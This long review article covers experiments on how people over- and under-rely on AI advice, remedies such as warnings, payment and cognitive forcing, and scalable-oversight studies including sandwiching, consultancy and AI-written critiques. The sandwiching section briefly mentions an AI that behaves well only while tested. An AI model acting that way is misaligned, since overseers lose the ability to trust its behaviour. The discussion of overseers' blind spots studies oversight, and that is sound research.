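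One of the experiments gave half of its 310 participants the option of seeing an AI answer, which was always one of three wrong answers saved in advance. Participants without this option declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had it. In three later experiments, which measured the effect on accuracy, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI advice and 9.2% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1%.

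In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, people's confidence averaged 30 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence averaged 76 and they got 10% right.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these results cannot show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, but every newer model they tried failed on the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues also say it is untested whether people are as likely to give up answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

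They argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. That does not follow, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know at the time. Participants had little way of knowing that the questions had been chosen so that the AI would get them wrong. People have little reason to write "I don't know" if they have forgotten the colour of a football shirt, get an answer from a source that is normally good at facts, and lose nothing by repeating it.

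The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the AI led people to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right on roughly 18 of every 100 questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked other sources, so the AI may have replaced web searches as well as people's own memory.

### Too little weight on the AI

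Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Yet a large experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) suggests that people often give AI too little weight.

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. The experimenters had adjusted the AI's probabilities to make them well calibrated. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding of it. They also paid participants for accuracy and revealed the right answer after each statement.

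Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. But how they compared with the AI depended on its confidence. When it gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

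People could have made this mistake by distrusting the AI or by thinking too highly of their own evidence. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with what they had found out for themselves. A simple version of the model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false:

log-odds of the final judgement = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from own evidence

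If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, the best value for both b and c is 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a b of 0.8 and a c of 1.6, so participants gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and a participant's own research suggests 30%. With both weights at 1, the combined probability is 63%, so the participant should call the statement true. With the estimated weights, it is 44%, so the participant calls the statement false.

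In their fuller model, correcting overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The overconfidence was also directly visible in the slider responses, since 29% of the statements that participants marked as certainly false were true.

An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite cause among radiologists, with a b of 0.26 and a c of 0.87. In the same example, those weights give 41%, so a radiologist would also reject the AI's view, but out of distrust in the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to help. This is only a hypothesis, since the two groups did different tasks.

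Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. People can therefore put in less effort because of an AI and still give it too little weight, so shorter checking times alone do not show over-reliance.

The better AI gets, the more accuracy people lose by under-relying on it. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on a sample of the statements, and it classified 86.4% correctly when it could search the web. They predict that people shown its probabilities would classify only 83.0% correctly if they responded as participants did to GPT-4o.

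### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how often the AI was wrong. An experimenter can observe over-reliance only when the AI is wrong and under-reliance only when it is right, so Marcoccia and colleagues could hardly have found under-reliance with an AI that almost always failed. Shaw and Nave's experiment, now a leading example of over-reliance, allowed for both. When the chatbot was set to be right, participants solved 71% of the puzzles, although they could have solved all of them by asking it and copying the answer. Most of the shortfall came from people who never opened the chat. They missed out on correct advice, though they had no way of knowing it would be correct.

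The researchers also used different standards. Shaw and Nave counted how often people accepted a wrong answer, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared people's overall accuracy with what they could have achieved by following a calibrated probability. One person can fail by both standards. The person in the worked example accepted 84% of the AI's errors and still overruled it too often.

Participants also had more evidence of their own in some experiments than in others. In the fact-checking experiment, they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, so they had evidence they could overrate. Someone who cannot remember the colour of a cartoon turtle has no evidence to weigh against the AI's answer. In the trap puzzles, a person's first instinct often supports the planted error.

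The form of the advice may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues showed people a probability with no reasons, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave one definite answer and justified it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older experiments on advice, where the adviser usually gave only a number, people typically moved about a third of the way towards it, less than would have served them best. A fluent answer may be harder to discount than a number alone, though none of these three studies compared the two forms directly.

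Whether people chose to consult the AI explains at most part of the difference between these results. Shaw and Nave's 80% covers only people who had opened the chat, and they presumably wanted help more than those who left it closed. But in the last film experiment people saw the AI's answer without asking for it, and they still almost stopped saying "I don't know". The fact-checkers also saw the AI's view without asking, but they gave it too little weight. They had been told how reliable it was and, unlike the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they had money at stake and got feedback after every statement. To find out which of these differences matters most, an experimenter would have to put the same questions to similar people and separately vary the form of the advice, the information about its reliability and the rewards.

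## Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from accepting wrong AI answers, including explanations, warnings and cash rewards. The best remedy would raise people's sensitivity, meaning they would reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

### Explanations

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people classified product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, although in theory an explanation lets people follow the AI's reasoning and spot mistakes in it.

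Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this with mazes. Solving a large maze takes time, but anyone can quickly see whether a route drawn through it crosses a wall. When the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

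A language model's explanation is usually easy to read but harder to check. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT's explanations to check claims worked faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. The explanations gave them less to read, but they still had to verify the facts. In the more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made almost no difference to how often people overrode wrong advice.

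A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people performed with AI. Because that result is an average, explanations could still help in tasks like the maze, where people can check an explanation without already knowing the answer.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its output. Doctors and pilots already use checklists for this purpose. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice by having some participants answer before they saw the advice and having others wait for it or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who received it with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. Steven Shaw, who ran the cognitive surrender experiments with Gideon Nave, also recommends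 that people who want to protect their critical thinking form an answer before consulting the AI, as he said in an interview with Dolan.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft written by GPT-4o. Three plans contained a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

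Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues used the written feedback to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

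The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, as better sensitivity would produce. But the only significant difference in either rate was that this group over-relied less than the "what if" group, which had the highest rate of over-reliance. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance, but they have shown only that it worked better than the "what if" exercise.

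Even that result is uncertain, because a second analysis in the same paper gives the opposite result. After adjusting for the task and for personal traits, Ghosh and colleagues estimate accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group with no exercise and 58% for the "what if" group. The same analysis suggests that faulty work was easier to judge than sound work, although the raw results show the opposite. If wrong judgements were coded as right ones in the statistical model, that would explain both reversals, but the paper does not report such an error.

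Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one alone, but the group that did both was not significantly more accurate than any other group. A designer who relied on users' ratings could therefore choose an exercise that takes more effort but doesn't help users catch more errors.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings make people check advice that they would otherwise accept, in three experiments at the University of Deusto and online. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy, according to whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's verdict appeared above each picture. In the first experiment, with 175 students, the AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures but wrong on every picture with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

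Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these pictures. Those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy, but the difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for telling people about the error rate than for either wording.

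Vicente and Matute also recorded mistakes on the mirror-image pictures, with 60% dark cells, where the AI was right. A mistake on these pictures meant rejecting good advice. Such mistakes rose only from 5% with no information to 7% with the "20% wrong" message, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity (d') rose from about 2.2 to 2.6, so the students seem to have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Response bias (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, which means they also became readier to reject the AI's advice.

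The second experiment, with 198 people online, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible". People who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, while those who did not see it misclassified about 30%. Both groups misclassified about 6% of the mirror-image pictures. The warning therefore reduced over-reliance without visibly increasing under-reliance.

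The warning probably worked so well because participants could do the task themselves. They had practised it, and the answer was visible in the picture. A warning can prompt people to look again, but a layperson rechecking an answer about contract law may still miss an error.

Even on this simple task, the warning did not remove all the harm. The third experiment added a group that classified the pictures without AI, and people with the AI's help made more errors than this group even if they had seen the warning. An AI that was wrong less often, or on harder pictures, might have helped more than it hurt.

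### Money and feedback

People may also accept bad advice because they have little reason to make an effort. In their third experiment on cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave offered about half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer and an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

Among people who opened the chatbot, the share who rejected its faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. They also rejected less of its correct advice, 8% instead of 12%. This is strong evidence that they were better at telling faulty advice from correct advice, since people who had only grown more suspicious would have rejected more of both.

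| Remedy | Wrong advice rejected, without and with the remedy | Right advice rejected, without and with the remedy | d', without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that 20% of advice is wrong (Vicente and Matute) | 71%, 87% | 5%, 7% | 2.2, 2.6 |
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | 70%, 83% | 6%, 6% | 2.1, 2.5 |
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20%, 42% | 12%, 8% | 0.3, 1.2 |

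The d' values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison between rows.

Much of the improvement in the last row probably came from better puzzle-solving. Each participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot, and the share who solved it rose from 42% to 64% with payment and feedback. People who can work out the answer themselves can more easily notice that the AI's answer is wrong. The feedback may also have taught participants that the obvious answer was usually a trap.

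Even with payment and feedback, people accepted 58% of the faulty advice they saw. Those who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles solved 85% when it was set to give correct answers and 41% when it was set to give faulty ones.

Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, they cannot tell which one helped. In the film-question experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment separately. Participants in the paid condition gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". In the first of these experiments, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with access to AI from 10% to 17%. Those who were paid also asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those who were not.

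Money had less effect on how often people answered "I don't know". In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI. With money at stake, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, while those without it got 27%. Because the AI was almost always wrong, people could have improved their scores just by trusting all its answers less. The experiment therefore cannot show whether money made them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

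Feedback also requires known answers, so a company can give it on planted errors or on cases that somebody later resolves, but not on questions that nobody can yet answer.

### Web search beside the chatbot

Many chatbot users have access to a search engine, so they should be able to check answers easily. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was wrong on about half the questions. A browser extension recorded which sites participants visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories.

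Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They visited them more often if they thought the question would be hard for a chatbot, and less often if they generally trusted chatbots.

Neither belief helped people much in telling right answers from wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots agreed more with both, while people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed less with both. Tone had a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues gave half of the participants a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, which is the result they emphasise. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly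 missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people more likely to agree, whether the answer is right or wrong.

People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They were not significantly more likely to reject its answer, but they more often chose the correct one from the four options. This knowledge may therefore have helped them correct errors more than notice them.

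Visiting a greater number of ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. People may have searched longest when they were most confused, so this result does not show that searching was useless. Yazan and colleagues also took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a genus rather than a single animal. Someone who searched quickly could easily have found apparent support for the mosquito.

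Consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, but the link was significant only when the chatbot was right. Checking with a second AI may have made people more confident in correct answers without helping them spot wrong ones. The experiment shows that over-reliance can persist when people have a search engine, but because everyone had one, it doesn't show how much worse over-reliance would have been without it.

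### When the AI expresses doubt

If an AI marks the answers that are uncertain, people can focus their checking on those. The benefit depends on whether it marks wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones as uncertain. Someone who rejects every marked answer will reject 80% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 10% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate), even if they know nothing about the subject. If the AI marks answers at random, the same person will gain no sensitivity.

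In 2024 Kim and colleagues tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance on it. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants could also consult other sources, but Yazan and colleagues note that people with the AI's help were still less accurate overall than people without it.

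A probability can express doubt more precisely than words. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, calibrated probabilities seem to have led people to focus their effort on the statements where it helped most, although they still overruled the AI's confident judgements too often. A chatbot's ordinary wording has not been calibrated in this way, and Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty.

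### What happens to people's own skill

Several of these remedies depend on people being able to judge the answer themselves, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. In the tissue experiments, Vicente and Matute eventually switched the AI off and asked participants to continue alone. In the second experiment, participants who had not seen the warning then misclassified about 28% of the kind of picture the AI had got wrong, while those who had seen it misclassified about 14%. Some participants had apparently learned the AI's mistake, and the warning partly protected against this.

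*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone.

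Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and week four. Almost all of the decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Their accuracy on real items hardly changed, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

This decline is measured from a test that participants took after talking to the chatbot in the first session, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started". Participants' scores at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. Those scores fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a margin of error from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

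The larger decline could therefore reflect tiredness or a temporary loss of vigilance just after using the chatbot. Every participant used AI, so Rani and colleagues cannot tell whether people would have done just as badly after a month of judging news without it. They also used only 49 news items, so differences in difficulty between sessions may have affected the results. The clearest finding is that people did not improve, despite repeated conversations with a chatbot that explained its reasoning.

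The researchers had removed in advance every item that the chatbot misclassified, so participants had good reason to trust it. They changed their minds in four out of five conversations that they had started with the wrong answer. An overseer who stops checking a system because it has always been right may do well until it starts to fail.

Danry told MIT News that AI systems that ask questions are better than those that give answers at helping people learn to judge for themselves. The conversations provide some support for this, since guided questions were associated with better detection of fake items afterwards. But the correlation was only 0.29, and Rani and colleagues tested many conversational strategies, so at least one correlation that strong could easily have appeared by chance. They did not randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers, and doing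 so is the obvious next experiment.

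## Using AI help to check a more capable AI

Warnings, payment and feedback worked best on tasks that people could do themselves, such as judging whether most cells in a picture were dark. An overseer who doesn't know enough to judge an answer needs help as well as a reason to check it again. An AI can provide that help, perhaps even the one that gave the answer, but its help may contain the same mistakes as its answers.

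### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to test whether such help works, known as sandwiching. People who know less about a task than the AI try to get reliable answers out of it, and experts who know more than the AI only score the result at the end. If the laypeople do nearly as well as the experts, their method worked without anyone who could check the answers directly. Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an early language model that had absorbed a lot of medical knowledge but tended to write like a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

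Cotra hoped that such methods would carry over to systems that know more than every expert, where nobody could do the scoring. Cotra also acknowledged that the design does not directly address an AI that behaves well only while people are testing it. One reader was doubtful, arguing that a business owner who knows no law will usually get a worse contract from a lawyer than an owner with legal training would, and that centuries of practice have not solved that problem.

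Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. They used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could question the AI, an early Anthropic chatbot, however they liked but could not retrain it. All questions had four options. One group answered questions from MMLU, a test set that ranges from school subjects to professional ones. Another group had at most five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words. That was too little time to read the story, but the AI had the full text.

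| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better on both tasks than either people or the AI alone. But these averages come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues hired five for each and excluded one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI, so there was a reason to exclude them, but doing so also made it harder to see cases where the AI's help is useless. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people overseeing a truly superior system would not. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy hardly rose between the first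 and second halves.

Access to the AI raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, which was slightly above their accuracy. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers into a weighted vote, the answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of these conversations and looked for what had helped people succeed. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that participants did well by cross-examining the AI, for instance by asking about each option separately. On the exam questions, however, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger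 AI. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they could and accepted the AI's answers to the others.

By a rough calculation, copying the AI whenever they don't know the answer could raise participants' scores from 57% to about 76%. The real participants scored 75% with the AI's help. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options, so to score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. It also assumes that the AI is right on 57% of the questions they don't know, the same rate as on the others. If the AI does worse on the questions that people can't answer, copying it would score less than 76%, and some of the real gain would have to come from checking its answers.

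The strategy is sensible for someone who wants right answers, but it stops being oversight as AI improves. Suppose a later model correctly answers every question the participants can answer and 95% of the rest. People using the strategy would score 97%, the same as the model alone. The model's errors would all be on questions these people could not answer themselves, so they would approve every error.

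The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way. Hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more errors, even if questioning the AI helped. The story questions also provide better evidence that people really checked the AI's claims. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions, and they note that few participants could have known the answers without reading the story. Some participants asked the AI for a quotation and then looked it up in the text, which let them test a claim without relying on the AI.

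### The choice of baseline

Many researchers test whether an aid works by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and a person decides whether to accept that answer. The person can often ask the adviser questions. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

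Suppose an AI answers 75% of questions correctly, and an aid raises laypeople's accuracy to 70%. People who believe whatever the AI tells them would score 50% under ordinary consultancy and 75% under open consultancy. The aid therefore appears to raise accuracy by 20 points compared with ordinary consultancy but to lower it by 5 points compared with open consultancy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. It is still useful because it gives experimenters equal numbers of right and wrong answers to study and represents a worst case in which raters cannot tell them apart. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy.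 Open consultancy is closer to this everyday use, because nobody tells a chatbot to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. Under open consultancy, these judges were as easily convinced when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. A developer who trained the adviser on these judges' verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. However, the adviser in that experiment had not been trained to persuade, and Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) requires that training.

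### Questioning the chatbot

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who knew little about a subject could still answer more accurately than an AI by talking to it. They recruited 192 people online and gave each one four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants first gave their own answers, which were right 55% of the time, and then questioned GPT-3.5. The researchers told them which tactics had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking for separate facts before asking for an answer. They had also chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, would get three of each person's four right.

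Half of the participants just talked to the chatbot. They got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by copying its direct answers. The other half first read two short arguments by the chatbot, one for each option, and got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the chatbot's 75%. The overall benefit of reading the arguments was not statistically significant either.

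Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations and found that in 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so people could succeed by believing it. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that participants also missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the chatbot had got right, more than the 72 they got right when it had been wrong.

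People who read the arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong, without a detectable loss on the others. If that holds up, the arguments helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones and did not just make them more suspicious. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the same people gave less accurate probabilities overall, partly because they were less confident in a chatbot that was usually right.

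Looking for contradictions would also work less well against a more capable AI. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail if the AI gave consistent but mistaken answers or hid its errors well.

### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

In the main experiment, freelancers researched 48 questions on the web. This was meant to give people a better chance, because they could find evidence that did not come from the AI. All 106 participants saw GPT-4's answers, which put them in open consultancy. Those answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also had GPT-4's six suggestions for what to look up. For one Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 suggested checking the exact meaning of the verb in each translation, which would have shown which translation was right.

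People with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and people without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with suggestions did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second wave of 39, who earned $15 for nearly every right answer, those with suggestions scored 75% against 74%. The suggestions also made people's confidence shift less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong.

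Poor suggestions were part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A model that misunderstands a question may fail to identify the facts that would expose its mistake.

The most worrying result appeared in both groups. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' confidence in its answer, which they reported with sliders, rose after they read it, as one would expect, and rose again after they researched it, even in the wave that paid for right answers. They showed some discernment, since they moved further towards its answer when it was right.

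Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants had read a plausible answer from a system they knew was usually right, and they seem to have looked for evidence that supported it and accepted whatever fitted. One participant researched hearsay, the rule on when a court may hear second-hand statements, and found several exceptions that seemed to support GPT-4's wrong answer. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer," the participant wrote. Others also treated finding no contradiction as confirmation.

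Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the searcher would probably have missed one anyway. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right. Because they know little about the subject, their search will turn up nothing against the answer 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Finding nothing should therefore raise their confidence only to 77%. Across many questions, people who correctly judged how well their searches detect errors would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers.

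Zhang and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of how a person could safely accept an AI's claim. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies. Their example is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, testing 25 of them at random against the records gives a 50% chance of finding the fault. Asking the AI to explain the schedule may help the organiser decide what to test, but the explanation is not evidence by itself. More checks also create more chances for human error. An organiser who tests all 50 requirements and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of tests will approve a sound schedule only about 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the theory on people, and many questions, including most of those on contract law, have no such list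 of requirements.

The rise in confidence may have a cause other than confirmation bias. There were only 12 wrong answers, and the web may have been misleading on those questions, especially if GPT-4 had learned its mistakes from similar pages. An experimenter could test this by having some people do their research before seeing the AI's answer and others after, then comparing the two groups' confidence in the wrong option.

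Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer the questions with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among people who had seen GPT-4's answer without suggestions. Two of the ten got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. One would expect this pattern if seeing the answer pulled good and bad researchers alike towards the AI's own score. But the experimenters did not assign people to the web-search group at random, and ten people are too few to show that the AI held anyone back.

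Recchia and colleagues tested simple aids on questions with two options, and they caution against drawing broader conclusions about scalable oversight from their failure to find a benefit. Expert judges or stronger protocols might suffer less from confirmation bias. However, the researchers knew of no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser.

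An overseer might be swayed by an AI's answer without seeing it. Someone deciding whether a powerful model shares its developers' aims can guess what the model would say. If they already trust it on most subjects, they may start with the same bias as the freelancers who had read GPT-4's answer.

### Critiques written by AI

A critique names a specific fault, so a person can check it directly. This should help wherever confirming a fault is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique would point out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Paid reviewers listed as many faults as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written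 by an AI model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

Reviewers with the AI's critiques reported about 50% more faults than reviewers without them. They might have done so just by accepting bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate fault that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms to be valid, and 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms.

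The percentage barely changed, but the number of false criticisms rose. Valid criticisms increased from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones increased from about 0.2 to 0.4. Reviewers also edited only 15% of the AI critiques they used. The experiment shows that critiques helped people find real faults, but not how often critiques would lead people to reject a sound summary.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their answers were also harder to criticise. They found that models were better at telling good answers from bad than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, and saw no clear sign that this gap was closing. A model may therefore recognise a bad answer without giving the overseer a usable reason to reject it.

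OpenAI applied the method to computer code two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors could test their bugs on an earlier critic and were asked to use ones it sometimes missed. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the model was rewarded in training for critiques like the ones they preferred.

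CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. In blind comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, so part of an AI critic's advantage can come from objecting more often.

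Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts did better on this trade-off. They wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They also included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did on its own, though still more than contractors working without AI. They often deleted some of the AI's comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad objections.

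McAleese and colleagues also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the model reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% appears to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers generally. Reviewers may also have marked an answer down because they had just read a criticism of it.

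Neither experiment tested whether critiques lead to a better AI system, which is the purpose of collecting ratings for training. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that a critic could add its own consistent errors to the ratings, which might make the trained system worse. The code samples were also short, whereas AI agents now make changes across many files.

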